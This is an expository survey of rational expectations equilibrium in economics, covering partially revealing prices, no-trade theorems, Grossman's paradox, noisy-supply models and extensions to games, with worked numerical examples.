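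Pesce, Urbinati and Yannelis (2023), in *On the Limit Points of an Infinitely Repeated Rational Expectations Equilibrium*, give an example in which the state can be learned from the trades but not from the price. Three traders exchange two goods, and one of them, chosen at random, starts with an extra unit of the first good. The total supply never changes, and all three always want to spend half their wealth on each good, so the price is the same whoever gets the extra unit. The trader who gets it knows who has it, while the other two know only that they do not. Anyone who could see how much each trader ended up with would also know, because the one who started with the extra unit ends up with more of both goods. *Partial Revelation with Rational Expectations* (1998) presents an equilibrium that reveals even less, in which nobody knows the state or how much anyone else traded.

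These examples depend on specially chosen tastes or supplies. A model without traders who buy and sell at random needs some other feature to keep prices only partially revealing after small changes.

The real value of a nominal asset, such as a bond that pays $100 next year, depends on next year's price level. If there are too few assets to insure against every state, market clearing does not determine those price levels, so a theorist can choose them to make two joint signals lead to the same asset prices. Citanna and Villanacci prove in *Existence and Regularity of Partially Revealing Rational Expectations Equilibrium in Finite Economies* that such markets have equilibria for any pattern of revelation, from prices that reveal nothing to prices that reveal everything. This solves the existence problem but leaves the theory with no prediction about how much people learn from prices.

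Aversion to ambiguity, a dislike of gambles with unknown odds, can also provide slack. De Castro and colleagues cite work by Scott Condie and Jayant Ganguli on partly revealing equilibria with ambiguity-averse traders. In one version of the two-asset market, the first asset pays out if a company wins a contract and the second pays out if it loses. The informed trader thinks the chance of winning is between 45 and 65 percent after one signal, and between 35 and 55 percent after the other. She judges every portfolio by the least favourable probability in the range.

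At a price of 0.5, the informed trader keeps one unit of each asset after either signal, because buying more of the first looks bad if the company's chance is at the bottom of the range, and buying more of the second looks bad if it is at the top. An uninformed trader whose weights are 0.4 and 0.6 averages them to 0.5 and does the same, so the market clears at 0.5 in both states. If the uninformed trader's average were 0.52, the market would clear at that price in both states, because it is also inside both of the informed trader's ranges. These uninformed weights left the original market without an equilibrium.

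### Changing the definition

Other economists have changed the definition of equilibrium so that one always exists. De Castro and colleagues drop the requirement that a trader trade the same amount in states she cannot tell apart. In their version of Kreps's market, the price is 3 whatever the mean, and the uninformed trader sells one unit if the mean is 4 and two units if it is 5. They suggest thinking of her trade as a contract she signs now for a quantity that the market determines later.

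She accepts this because she judges the contract by its worst case, a mean of 4, where selling one unit is the best she can do. If the mean is 5, she is better off, and how much better makes no difference to her. So she would be equally content with a contract under which she sold 5.8 units, or bought 1.8, when the mean was 5. An imaginary auctioneer then picks the quantity that clears the market.

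With this change, every full communication equilibrium counts as a rational expectations equilibrium, even if its prices reveal nothing. De Castro and colleagues also show that their equilibrium is efficient and, with a narrower form of these preferences, that nobody gains by misreporting what they know. But the definition drops expected utility and no longer explains how information reaches the uninformed trader's side of the market. The auctioneer has to choose a different quantity in each state, which requires information that she does not have.

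Pesce and colleagues propose using an equilibrium in which all traders have the same information. It always exists, because traders who have nothing to learn from one another are in an ordinary market. In the two-asset market with uninformed weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the price would be 0.5 whether both traders knew the state or neither did. Existence becomes a problem only when one trader knows the state and the other does not, which is the case Radner wanted to explain.

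Pesce and colleagues defend their proposal by arguing that traders who repeatedly observe equilibrium prices and final holdings can come to share the same information. But in one of their own examples, the price and each trader's final holdings are the same in every state, so traders who start with different information still have different information however often they trade. And in a market with no equilibrium, traders would have no equilibrium prices to observe.

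Dutta and Morris (1997), in *The Revelation of Information and Self-Fulfilling Beliefs*, relax Radner's assumptions about traders' beliefs. Radner's traders agree on the forecast function and expect a single price for each joint signal. Dutta and Morris instead represent each trader's beliefs as a joint probability distribution over states and prices, so that several prices may be possible in one state. The beliefs are self-fulfilling if every price that traders consider possible clears the market.

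The market with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 still has no equilibrium under this approach. If some price could occur in both states, the uninformed trader would want the same amount in both and the informed trader would not, so that price could not clear the market in both. If each price could occur in only one state, it would reveal that state and would therefore have to be 0.5. But then 0.5 would occur in both states, which contradicts the assumption that each price occurs in only one.

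Glycopantis, Muir and Yannelis (2005), in *Non-implementation of rational expectations as a perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, object to Radner's equilibrium even where it exists, because a trader may gain by hiding what she knows. In their example, a trader sometimes has ten units of a good and sometimes seven, and her partner cannot always tell which. If she has ten and they trade at the revealing equilibrium, her utility is 4.85. If she pretends to have seven, they trade on the terms for that case. She then has four units of each good plus the three she hid, which gives her a utility of √(4 × 7) = 5.29. De Castro and colleagues cite an example in which this problem remains with a large number of traders, even though each is a tiny part of the market.

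Glycopantis and colleagues prefer a solution called the private core. An allocation is in the private core if no group of traders could make all its members better off by trading among themselves, when each person's trades may depend only on that person's own information. The private core exists under standard assumptions, including in Kreps's market, and gives nobody a reason to lie, but it has no prices for traders to learn from.

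## Trade and the incentive to gather information when prices reveal it

In a revealing equilibrium, a trader who has spent a month studying a company knows no more when she trades than one who has only looked at the price. This makes it hard to explain why anyone trades on private information or pays to get it.

### Why private information alone does not cause trade

Suppose Ann and Bob are considering a one-dollar bet on whether a company will win a contract. Ann would bet that it wins and Bob that it loses. The evidence can take five forms, and both agree on the probability of each combination of evidence and result.

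| Evidence | Company wins | Company loses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Ann cannot tell 1 from 2 or 3 from 4, and Bob cannot tell 2 from 3 or 4 from 5. If the evidence is 3, both want to bet. Ann knows only that it is 3 or 4, so she thinks the company has a 0.20/0.30 = 2/3 chance of winning. Bob knows only that it is 2 or 3, so he thinks the company has a 2/3 chance of losing.

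Ann might ask what Bob's willingness to bet implies. If the evidence were 4, Bob would know only that it was 4 or 5, and would put the chance of a loss at 0.25/0.45 = 5/9. He would accept the bet whether the evidence was 3 or 4, so Ann learns nothing from his acceptance and still wants to bet. Bob can reason the same way about her.

If Ann thinks further, she will realise that Bob would recognise evidence 1, which favours her, and refuse to bet. So when she knows that the evidence is 1 or 2 and Bob accepts, it must be 2, and the company will probably lose. She should therefore refuse whenever she knows it is 1 or 2. Similarly, Bob should refuse whenever he knows it is 4 or 5. Suppose again that the evidence is 3. Ann knows that Bob would refuse if it were 4, so if he accepts, it must be 3 and the odds are even. Bob concludes the same, so if they dislike risk even slightly, neither will bet.

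Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, use this bet to illustrate a general no-trade theorem. It has four premises:

- No trader likes risk for its own sake.
- Before the signals arrive, the allocation is efficient, so no contract that depends on the state could make one trader better off without making another worse off.
- Traders agree on how likely each signal is in each state, although they may disagree about how likely the states are.
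- When they trade, it is common knowledge that the trade is feasible and that everyone accepts it.

Under these premises, strictly risk-averse traders do not trade after receiving their signals. Risk-neutral traders may trade, but doing so makes nobody better off.

To prove this, suppose that everyone accepts some trade and at least one trader strictly gains. Their acceptance is common knowledge, so they all know that an event has occurred throughout which they would all accept. Before the signals arrived, they could have signed a contract to make this trade if the event occurred and do nothing otherwise. Nobody would have expected to lose from that contract, and someone would have expected to gain. If the contract's payments depend on the signals as well as the state, the traders can replace the payments with their averages in each state. They agree on those averages because they agree on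 how likely the signals are in each state, and the change makes nobody worse off because nobody likes risk. The new contract depends only on the state and improves on the original allocation, which contradicts the premise that the allocation was efficient.

Milgrom and Stokey judge efficiency by what traders expect before they receive any signals. Economists define efficiency in several ways when people have private information, and Koutsougeras and Yannelis (2016), in *A Note on Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, restate the theorem using the definition they consider appropriate.

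Tirole (1982), in *On the Possibility of Speculation under Rational Expectations*, proves a similar result by adding up the traders' gains. He considers a purely speculative market, in which one trader's gain is another's loss and nobody can use the asset to insure other wealth. The traders share a common prior and a correct forecast function. Each can stay out of the market, so anyone who trades must expect a gain of at least zero, given her signal and the price. This is true for every signal she might have, so her expected gain given the price alone is also at least zero. The gains of all traders sum to zero, so these expected gains do too. Each must therefore be zero, and a risk-averse trader will not take a risk for no expected gain.

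Tirole compares this to a seminar speaker who offers to bet that his proposition is true. Only people with a counterexample will accept, so he should not make the offer.

Tirole's result requires a common prior, while Milgrom and Stokey allow traders to disagree about the state as long as they have already made any trades that this disagreement makes attractive. Minelli and Polemarchakis also point out that common knowledge concerns what people know in a particular state, while rational expectations concern the whole mapping from states to outcomes. In some games, one player can therefore gain from speculation at a rational expectations equilibrium, although it is never common knowledge that this is happening.

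### How trade can still occur

People do trade in financial markets, so at least one premise must fail there. A farmer may sell wheat futures at a small expected loss because she has a field of wheat and wants to reduce her risk. The starting allocation is then inefficient. It is also inefficient in the two-asset market with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Traders there exchange assets because their tastes differ, and they would make the same trades if everyone knew the state from the start.

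If two people disagree about what the same evidence implies, both can expect to profit from a bet. Tirole's sum then fails, because the two expected gains are calculated from different probabilities. A gambler who enjoys risk may accept an expected loss. If Ann and Bob each think only one step ahead, they will bet when the evidence is 3, because each knows that the other accepts but this is not common knowledge.

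Someone may also have to sell at any price, perhaps to pay a tax bill. Suppose buyers together want k(E − p) units at price p, where E is the asset's expected value. To sell x units, the seller must accept a price x/k below E, so the buyers together expect to gain x²/k at the seller's expense. All the buyers can expect a profit because Tirole's sum includes a seller who does not trade to make money.

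### What traders can learn from a price change

Prices can change even when nobody trades. Milgrom and Stokey consider a market that opens before the signals arrive and again afterwards. In the land example, suppose one asset pays a dollar if there is ore and another pays a dollar if there is none. After a good survey, the price of the first asset relative to the second triples, because a good reading is three times as likely with ore as without it.

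A trader can apply this threefold change to her own odds. If she gave ore a 1 in 4 chance, her odds go from 1:3 to 1:1, and if she gave it an even chance, they go from 1:1 to 3:1. She does not need to know anyone else's tastes, wealth or prior beliefs, whereas Radner's forecast function depends on all of them. This makes it more plausible that ordinary traders could draw the right inference, but only if the first round of trading was efficient and they agree on how likely the signals are.

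Even if the new prices do not reveal everything, each trader can ignore her own signal once she has seen how prices changed. Milgrom and Stokey say the price information "swamps" it. They then ask how information gets into prices if informed traders do not trade or do not use their own signals, and conclude that the answer requires a model of how prices form. Uneasy Money's *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) objects that rational expectations remove the need for such a model, because they assume that every trader can calculate the equilibrium price. Radner's definition does not assume this, but it leaves out how the market arrives at the right price.

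### Grossman's paradox

Sanford Grossman raised this problem in 1976 with a model in which each trader has a different piece of information. *On the Informational Role of Prices with Rational Expectations* (Qin and Hu, 2006) sets out the model and reexamines his conclusion.

Suppose there are three traders and a risky asset with a supply of one unit per trader. The payoff per unit is normally distributed with a mean of 10 and a variance of 1. Each trader's signal is the payoff plus an independent error, also with a variance of 1. The number of units a trader wants to hold is her expected payoff per unit minus the price, divided by the variance of the payoff given her information.

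If the signals are 9, 11 and 13, the best estimate from all the information is (10 + 9 + 11 + 13)/4 = 10.75, with a remaining variance of 1/4. At a price of 10.5, a trader who knows this estimate wants 0.25/0.25 = 1 unit, so the market clears. The equilibrium price is always 0.25 below the best estimate, so traders can work out the estimate from the price, and the trader who saw 9 therefore holds the same amount as the one who saw 13.

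At any other price, they would again infer an estimate 0.25 above the price and want one unit each. So every price clears the market, and their orders don't determine whether the price is 10.5 or 9.5. The forecast function satisfies Radner's definition, but the traders' information has no way to affect the price.

In the two-asset market, the informed trader's order depends on her signal, so the wrong price does not clear the market. If the price were 0.35 in state 1, for example, the two traders would together want about 2.57 units of the first asset, but there are only two.

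The paradox gets worse if signals cost money. When the price reveals everything, a trader can skip buying a signal and learn just as much from the price. But if all traders do this, the price reveals nothing, and a signal is worth buying. Grossman concluded that no equilibrium exists when information is costly. Radner raised this incentive problem in his 1979 paper.

Qin and Hu argue, contrary to Grossman, that there is an equilibrium in which nobody buys a signal. In the three-trader example, if nobody has a signal, the asset sells for 1 less than its expected payoff, to compensate buyers for risk. After allowing for that risk, buying a unit is worth 0.5 to each buyer. If one trader gets a signal and the price reveals it, everyone faces less risk, but the discount halves to 0.5 and buying a unit is worth only 0.25. That trader would therefore refuse the signal even if it were free.

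The disagreement is about what a trader expects to happen if she alone buys a signal. In Grossman's argument, she expects to trade on it at a price that still reveals nothing, while in Qin and Hu's she foresees that the price will reveal it. Milgrom and Stokey likewise argue that a trader with new information is never too small to affect prices. But Qin and Hu's equilibrium does not explain how prices come to contain costly information, since nobody in it gathers any.

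### How noisy supply makes information worth buying

In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Grossman and Stiglitz proposed that prices reveal only part of what informed traders know. In their model, the supply of the asset varies randomly and traders cannot observe it, so a high price may mean that informed traders have good news, or only that supply is low.

The asset pays θ + ε. Anyone can pay c to learn θ, but nobody can learn ε before trading. The supply of the asset per trader is x. We measure θ, ε and x as deviations from their averages, and assume they are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 1. We set traders' risk aversion to 1 and the interest rate to zero.

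An informed trader wants θ − p units at price p. Let D(p) be the amount an uninformed trader wants, and let λ be the share of traders who are informed. The market clears when

λ(θ − p) + (1 − λ)D(p) = x.

Rearranging gives

θ − x/λ = p − (1 − λ)D(p)/λ.

Uninformed traders can calculate the right-hand side from the price, so they learn θ − x/λ, which is θ plus noise with variance 1/λ². The noise shrinks as more traders become informed, because informed traders' orders then have a greater effect on the price. We can measure how informative the price is by the share of the variance of θ − x/λ that comes from θ, which is λ²/(1 + λ²).

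Suppose half the traders are informed. The equilibrium price is then p = (5/7)(θ − 2x). The price rises by 0.71 if θ is 1 above average, and also if θ is average but supply is 0.5 below average. Uninformed traders cannot tell these cases apart, so they raise their estimate of θ by only 0.2. When θ is in fact 1 above average, they each sell 0.29 units to the informed traders, who know that the asset is still cheap.

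An uninformed trader's remaining variance is 2 minus the informativeness of the price, and an informed trader's is 1, which comes from ε. Grossman and Stiglitz show that, with these preferences, information is worth half the natural logarithm of the ratio of the uninformed trader's variance to the informed trader's.

| Share of traders informed | Informativeness of price | Variance for the uninformed | Value of information |
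|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0 | 2.0 | 0.347 |
| Half | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.294 |
| All | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.203 |

If information costs 0.294, half the traders become informed. Information is worth less as more traders buy it, so if fewer than half were informed, it would be worth more than it costs and others would buy it, and if more than half were, some would stop. Nobody becomes informed at a cost of 0.347 or more, and everybody does below 0.203.

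When only some traders are informed, the value of information must equal its cost c, so the informativeness of the price is 2 − e^(2c), regardless of how much supply varies. Suppose we reduce the standard deviation of supply from 1 to v. The noise in θ − x/λ then has a variance of v²/λ². At a cost of 0.294, that variance must equal 4 to keep informativeness at 0.2, so the informed share λ is v/2.

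If supply varies a tenth as much as before, the share falls from 50 percent to 5 percent, and if it varies a hundredth as much, to 0.5 percent. The price's informativeness stays at 0.2 in each case. Less noise makes it easier to learn from the price, so fewer people buy information, and the price ends up as hard to learn from as before.

The informed share approaches zero as the noise shrinks, but with no noise at all there is no equilibrium. If any traders were informed, the price would reveal θ exactly, and they would gain nothing from the information they had paid for. A share of zero is not an equilibrium either, because the price would then reveal nothing and information would be worth 0.347, more than the 0.294 it costs.

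Trade also falls toward zero as noise does. With almost no informed traders and little variation in supply, nearly everyone has the same beliefs and holds about the same amount of the asset. If a market is costly to run, it may close before the noise disappears. Opening more markets can cause the same problem. Suppose people can also trade an asset that pays a dollar if the first one does better than average. Under weak assumptions, uninformed traders can then work out both θ and supply from the two prices. Grossman and Stiglitz conclude that traders have a reason to buy information only if there are fewer securities than states.

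### Dispersed information

All informed traders in Grossman and Stiglitz's model have the same information, so the price only has to convey it to the uninformed traders. Grossman's earlier paradox arose in a model where many traders have different signals. Diamond and Verrecchia (1981), in *Information Aggregation in a Noisy Rational Expectations Economy*, add noise to that model by giving each trader a random amount of the asset, which only she can observe.

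They also require information to affect the price only through traders' orders, which rules out full revelation in Grossman's model. Only the average signal matters in that model, so a revealing price would be the same when Ann sees 9 and Bob sees 13 as when they see the reverse. At that price, Ann places the same order whenever she sees 9, and so does Bob. If both see 9, they therefore place the same orders as in cases where the market cleared, and it clears at that price again. But the average signal is now lower, so the price cannot have revealed it.

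When traders' holdings are random, a high price may mean that others have favorable signals or that they own little of the asset. Diamond and Verrecchia measure how much a trader knows by precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. If there are T traders, and the prior precision, the precision of each signal and the variance of each holding are all 1, each trader's precision after seeing the price is 1 + (T + 1)/2.

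With nine traders, this is 6, compared with 2 if she used only her own signal and 10 if she knew all nine. Each of the other eight signals adds half as much as if she saw it directly. Her own signal still adds a full 1, so she has a reason to use it, and possibly to pay for it. Since her order depends on her signal, information can get into the price.

With a thousand traders, her precision is 501.5, and her own signal contributes only 1 of that. The random holdings are independent, so they largely average out, and she would lose little by ignoring her signal. Information stays valuable in a large market only if noise affects many traders at once, as the supply shock does in Grossman and Stiglitz's model.

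Martin Hellwig's 1980 model also combines dispersed signals with noise. He was concerned about another inconsistency, which he called "schizophrenia", where traders in a small market understand that the price reflects everyone's signals but ignore the effect of their own orders on it. Vives (2014), in *On the Possibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, explains that this is less of a problem in a large market because each trader's effect on the price is negligible. In other models, such as Albert Kyle's, traders account for their own effect on the price.

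### Does noise solve the problem?

Radner's definition allows for noise. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, the forecast function gives a price for each combination of θ and supply, but the price does not fully reveal θ. The model predicts that prices become more informative as information gets cheaper, and economists can use this prediction without knowing exactly how much noise there is.

But the noise has to come from someone's trades, and the no-trade theorem limits who that can be. Supply may vary because some people sell whatever the price, in which case they lose money on average to their buyers, or because people's holdings change and they trade to share risk. Grossman and Stiglitz assume the variation without explaining it. *Noise Traders* (Dow and Gorton, 2006) describes noise traders as agents whose existence is a theoretical hypothesis.

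Diamond and Verrecchia admit that random holdings may look artificial. They suggest that the noise stands for events such as changes in people's need for savings, or sales by heirs after a death has reduced the tax on their shares. These are real reasons to trade, and outsiders cannot easily observe them.

Diamond and Verrecchia also cite evidence that prices do not reveal everything. By the end of a month, each price that goes into the consumer price index is known to somebody. If the stock market combined all this information, announcing the index would not move stock prices, but a 1981 study by William Schwert found that it does. Diamond and Verrecchia acknowledge that a model with noise is harder to reject because it fits a wider range of results. Schwert's finding is evidence against full revelation, but it does not show that random supply is the reason.

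Vives offers a solution without noise, in which traders value the asset differently. A bank that bids for central bank funds, for example, cares about conditions that affect all banks and about its own need for cash. In his model, each trader gets a single signal about both. The price reveals the average value traders place on the asset, but each trader still needs her own signal to estimate its value to her. Her order depends on that signal, so her information can affect the price.

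This works only if the traders' values differ enough. Suppose each trader's value has a variance of 1, buying x units has an extra cost of x²/2, and the first small improvement in a signal's precision costs 0.08 per unit of precision. Traders then buy information if the correlation between their values is below 0.6. At correlations from 0.6 to 1 (where all traders value the asset equally), there is no equilibrium and Grossman's paradox returns.

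Rahi and Zigrand (2018), in *Information Acquisition, Price Informativeness, and Welfare*, also study traders with different valuations. They find that when private signals are noisy, discouraging traders from gathering information can make everyone better off, so how much prices reveal is not enough to judge a market by.

Adding noise to a model, in the form of random supply, is reasonable when people have known reasons to trade that others cannot observe, such as taxes, risks they want to insure or a need for cash. If everyone values the asset equally and has no such reason to trade, adding random supply leaves unexplained who is selling and why they accept the loss.

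## Rational expectations equilibrium in games, where players learn from actions

Firms can learn from where rivals open shops as well as from prices. Tully's, a Seattle coffee chain, initially planned to "open across the street from every Starbucks" because its founder thought Starbucks was good at finding locations. Paul Koh cites this plan in *Stable Outcomes and Information in Games*, which adapts Radner's equilibrium to games where players can see one another's choices.

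### Two chains and one site

Suppose two chains are each deciding whether to open at a site that is equally likely to be good or bad. Only chain 1 knows which. A chain that opens at a good site earns 3 if it is alone and 1 if the other chain opens too. A chain that opens at a bad site loses 3 in either case, and a chain that stays out earns zero.

Chain 1 does best to enter good sites and avoid bad ones, whatever chain 2 does. In a Bayes Nash equilibrium, chain 2 chooses before it sees what chain 1 does, so it has to treat good and bad sites alike. If it entered, it would earn 1 at good sites, which it would share with chain 1, and lose 3 at bad ones, for an average of −1, so it stays out. But when chain 1 opens, chain 2 learns that the site is good and regrets staying out, because it could have earned 1 there.

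In the only rational expectations equilibrium, both chains enter all the good sites and none of the bad ones. Chain 1 would change its decision if it were outside a good site or inside a bad one, so it enters only the good sites. Its choice reveals each site's quality to chain 2, which also wants to be in the good ones.

This lowers chain 1's average profit per site (counting the sites it avoids) from 1.5 to 0.5. It would do better if it could commit to opening at a third of the bad sites as well. A quarter of its shops would then be at bad sites, and chain 2 would expect to earn ¾ × 1 − ¼ × 3 = 0 by following it. If chain 2 stayed away, chain 1 would average 1 per site. But chain 1 would rather close the shops at the bad sites, so this outcome would not last. Minelli and Polemarchakis acknowledge that an equilibrium of this kind leaves out players' efforts to control what others learn.

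### Outcome functions

Radner's forecast function gives a price for each joint signal. Koh replaces it with an outcome function, an idea he takes from Qingmin Liu's work on matching. For each joint signal, an outcome function gives a list of actions, one for each player, or a probability for each possible list. The players see the list that comes up and use the outcome function to work out what the others may know. The outcome function is a rational expectations equilibrium if no player ever wants to change their own action after doing this.

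To state this exactly, let ω be the state, sᵢ player i's signal, and s the joint signal. Let a be the list of actions, aᵢ player i's own action, and a₋ᵢ everyone else's. The outcome function δ gives the probability δ(a|s) of each list after each joint signal, and uᵢ is player i's payoff. Then δ is a rational expectations equilibrium if

E[uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, ω) | sᵢ, a] ≥ E[uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ, ω) | sᵢ, a]

for every player i, every signal sᵢ and list a that can occur together, and every alternative action aᵢ′.

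In the two-chain game, let x be the probability that chain 1 enters alone when the site is good, and y the probability that it enters alone when the site is bad. When chain 2 sees chain 1 enter alone, it will stay out only if following would not be profitable on average, which means x × 1 − y × 3 ≤ 0. Chain 1 never stays in a bad site, so y is zero, and x must therefore be zero too.

Conditions like this one are linear in the probabilities that make up δ, so a computer can quickly check whether a game has an equilibrium by using linear programming, a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy linear inequalities. The two-chain game has only eight unknowns, one for each combination of the two joint signals and four possible lists of actions.

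Koh assumes that the outcome function is common knowledge, but the inequality only requires each player to know the function, not to know that the others know it.

### Pure Nash equilibria and existence

If all players know the state, they learn nothing from one another's actions. The condition then reduces to uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, ω) ≥ uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ, ω), which defines a pure Nash equilibrium, where nobody randomises. Koh therefore finds that, with complete information, a rational expectations equilibrium is a rule that picks a pure Nash equilibrium in each state.

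Some games have several pure Nash equilibria. Suppose a couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other prefers boxing. Both going to the opera is a pure Nash equilibrium, and so is both going to the boxing. An outcome function can pick either one, or choose between them at random with any odds, so there are infinitely many rational expectations equilibria.

Other games have no rational expectations equilibrium. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. Whatever they show, the loser would like to turn their coin over. The game has a Nash equilibrium in which both choose at random, but the loser regrets their choice as soon as they see the coins.

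Radner showed that markets without an equilibrium are exceptional when there are finitely many joint signals. The same is not true of games. If we change the payoffs in matching pennies slightly, the loser still wants to switch, so every game close enough to it also lacks an equilibrium. Private information does not cause this, since both players know everything about the game.

Koh's second result concerns games in which players know everything that affects their own payoffs except what the others will do. Suppose both chains know that a site is good, but each has an extra cost that only it knows, equally likely to be 0 or 1.5. A low-cost chain still earns 3 alone and 1 with a rival. A high-cost chain earns 1.5 alone and loses 0.5 with a rival.

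In one Bayes Nash equilibrium, chain 1 always enters and chain 2 enters only if its cost is low. When chain 1's cost is high, it expects to earn ½ × 1.5 − ½ × 0.5 = 0.5, but it regrets entering if chain 2 also enters. In a rational expectations equilibrium, chain 1 with the same high cost stays out when chain 2 enters. It does not need to know chain 2's cost, because that cost affects it only through chain 2's action, which it observes. The possible outcomes are therefore the same as if both chains knew both costs.

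In this class of games, players can thus reach the pure Nash outcomes of the complete-information game while knowing much less. The original two-chain game is different because chain 1's signal is about the site, and the site affects chain 2's profit whatever chain 1 does.

### Individual strategies and what they reveal

Minelli and Polemarchakis define the equilibrium through individual strategies instead. In Harsanyi's games, a player must take the same action in every state within a cell of their information partition. Minelli and Polemarchakis let a player's action differ between two states in a cell if another player's action does, because players can see each other's actions. In equilibrium, each player's strategy is the best available to them under this finer partition, given the other players' strategies.

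In the two-chain game, this gives the same answer as Koh's definition, but in other games the answers can differ. Suppose an established restaurant knows whether pizza or burgers will be popular in a town, but a newcomer doesn't. The newcomer wants to sell the popular dish. The established restaurant wants to cut its prices if the newcomer picks the popular dish, and to keep them unchanged otherwise. If both knew which dish was popular, the newcomer would sell it and the established restaurant would cut its prices.

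Under Minelli and Polemarchakis's definition, this game has no equilibrium. If the newcomer always sold the popular dish, the established restaurant would always cut its prices, so the newcomer could not learn from the price cuts which dish to sell. If the newcomer always sold pizza, the established restaurant would cut its prices only when pizza was popular, so the newcomer would know when to switch to burgers. Likewise, if it always sold burgers, it would know when to switch to pizza. The same circularity left the two-asset market with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 without an equilibrium.

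Koh's definition allows an equilibrium here, in which the newcomer always sells the popular dish. Each player conditions on the whole list of actions, including their own, so the newcomer can infer that pizza is popular from its own choice to sell it. This inference would make sense if the newcomer had chosen pizza after hearing gossip, but the game includes no gossip. Koh calls his approach "cooperative" and leaves open how the outcome function came about. Like de Castro and colleagues' version of Kreps's market, it solves the existence problem without explaining how the information reaches the person who needs it.

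### Why information becomes essentially symmetric

Minelli and Polemarchakis prove that, in their equilibrium, any remaining differences in information do not affect what players do. Let P* be the partition that groups two states together when each player takes the same action in both, so that it contains exactly what an outsider could learn by watching all the players. Let Qᵢ be player i's partition in equilibrium, which combines her private information with what she learns from the others' actions.

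1. Qᵢ is at least as fine as P*. Player i can tell two states apart if someone else acts differently in them, because she sees it. She can also tell them apart if she acts differently in them herself, because otherwise she could not follow her own strategy.
2. Her strategy is the best of all those she can follow with Qᵢ. She could also follow it with only P*, which separates any states in which she acts differently.
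3. Anything she could do with P* she can also do with Qᵢ. Since her strategy is the best in the larger set of strategies and belongs to the smaller set, it is the best in the smaller set too.

The same strategies would therefore be an equilibrium if every player had the information in P* and nothing more.

It also follows that everyone's actions are common knowledge. Aumann's test uses the finest partition that is at least as coarse as every Qᵢ. Since P* is also at least as coarse as every Qᵢ, that partition is at least as fine as P*. Its cell containing the true state therefore lies inside a cell of P*, and each player takes the same action throughout it. Conversely, if the actions in a Bayes Nash equilibrium are common knowledge, the equilibrium is a rational expectations equilibrium, because nobody learns anything by seeing the actions.

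Minelli and Polemarchakis apply this to a game in which people guess a number and lose the square of their error, so the best guess is the number's expected value. If they share a common prior, they must all make the same guess in equilibrium, but they may fail to pool what they know. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, and Ann sees one while Bob sees the other. The number is 1 if the coins match and 0 if they do not. However each coin lands, Ann and Bob each think the chance of a match is one half, so both guess ½. Neither learns anything from the other's guess, so neither has a reason to change their own, even though combining what they saw would reveal the number.

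### Speculation that nobody wants to leave

Minelli and Polemarchakis's example of speculation in equilibrium has two equally likely states, and only player 1 knows which has occurred. Each player can bet or veto. The table gives player 1's payoff first and player 2's second.

| State | Player 1's action | Player 2 bets | Player 2 vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bets | 1, −1 | −1, 0 |
| 1 | Vetoes | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |
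| 2 | Bets | −1, 1 | −1, 0 |
| 2 | Vetoes | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose both players always bet. Player 2 learns nothing from player 1's bet, because player 1 bets in both states. Her expected payoff is zero, the same as from a veto. Player 1 gets 1 in state 1 and −1 in state 2, and a veto would not change either payoff. Neither player wants to switch, so this is a rational expectations equilibrium.

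In state 1, player 1 is better off than if both had used their vetoes, while player 2 thinks she is no worse off. But it is not common knowledge that both are willing to speculate. As far as player 2 knows, it could be state 2, in which player 1 would rather both had used their vetoes.

Tirole's no-trade argument does not apply because it requires that traders can stay out whenever they expect a loss, and in state 2 player 1 expects a loss that they cannot avoid by acting alone. Minelli and Polemarchakis show that speculation disappears if universal veto is the only outcome that gives every player at least the payoff their veto guarantees. This condition holds in ordinary asset markets where the starting allocation is efficient and traders strictly dislike risk.

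### What players get to observe

Whether people regret a choice depends on what they see afterwards. *Posterior Implementability in a Two-Person Decision Problem* (Green and Laffont, 1987) studies two parties with private information who exchange messages about a joint decision, such as whether to start a business together. Each sees the other's message, but not the information behind it, and can then revise their own. The decision becomes final only when both are satisfied.

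Suppose two partners each privately get a reading that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. To each of them, the business is worth twice their own reading plus the other's, minus 1.5. The business goes ahead only if both say yes, and each says yes if their own reading is at least 0.4. A partner who hears a yes infers that the other's reading is between 0.4 and 1, or 0.7 on average. With a reading of r, that partner expects to gain 2r + 0.7 − 1.5, which is positive exactly when r is above 0.4. A partner who hears a no can't change the outcome. So neither partner wants to change their answer after hearing the other's.

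If they announced their exact readings instead, a partner with a reading of 0.45 might learn that the other's was 0.4. The business would then be worth 0.9 + 0.4 − 1.5 = −0.2 to that partner, who would back out. Green and Laffont explain that fully truthful reports usually reveal too much for both parties to stay satisfied, so the parties have to communicate more coarsely.

Their main theorem covers decisions between two options when a higher reading is good news for both parties. Across all readings, the probability of going ahead can take at most two values. On a graph of the two readings, a staircase-shaped boundary separates the regions where each value applies. Without the chance to revise, parties could use rules in which the probability changes gradually.

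Minehart and Scotchmer (1999), in *Ex Post Regret and the Decentralized Sharing of Information*, study regret after players observe one another's actions, and relate it to herding, where people copy what others do. Minelli and Polemarchakis's result suggests why regret and herding are related, because if everyone has the same payoffs and these do not depend on what others do, essentially symmetric information leads everyone to the same choice, barring ties.

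Ehud Kalai's hindsight stability is a stronger condition, under which no player wants to change their action even after learning everyone else's actions and private information. In an example from *Ex-Post Stability in Large Games* (Kalai, 2001), two players each choose computer I or computer M. Each has a two-thirds chance of being an extrovert, who wants to match the other's choice, and a one-third chance of being an introvert, who wants to differ. In one Bayes Nash equilibrium, extroverts choose I and introverts choose M.

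Two extroverts are happy with this, but they meet only 4/9 of the time. Two introverts both end up with M and both want to switch. When an extrovert meets an introvert, the extrovert wants to switch, and after any switch one of them wants to switch again, because they are playing matching pennies. This game therefore has no rational expectations equilibrium.

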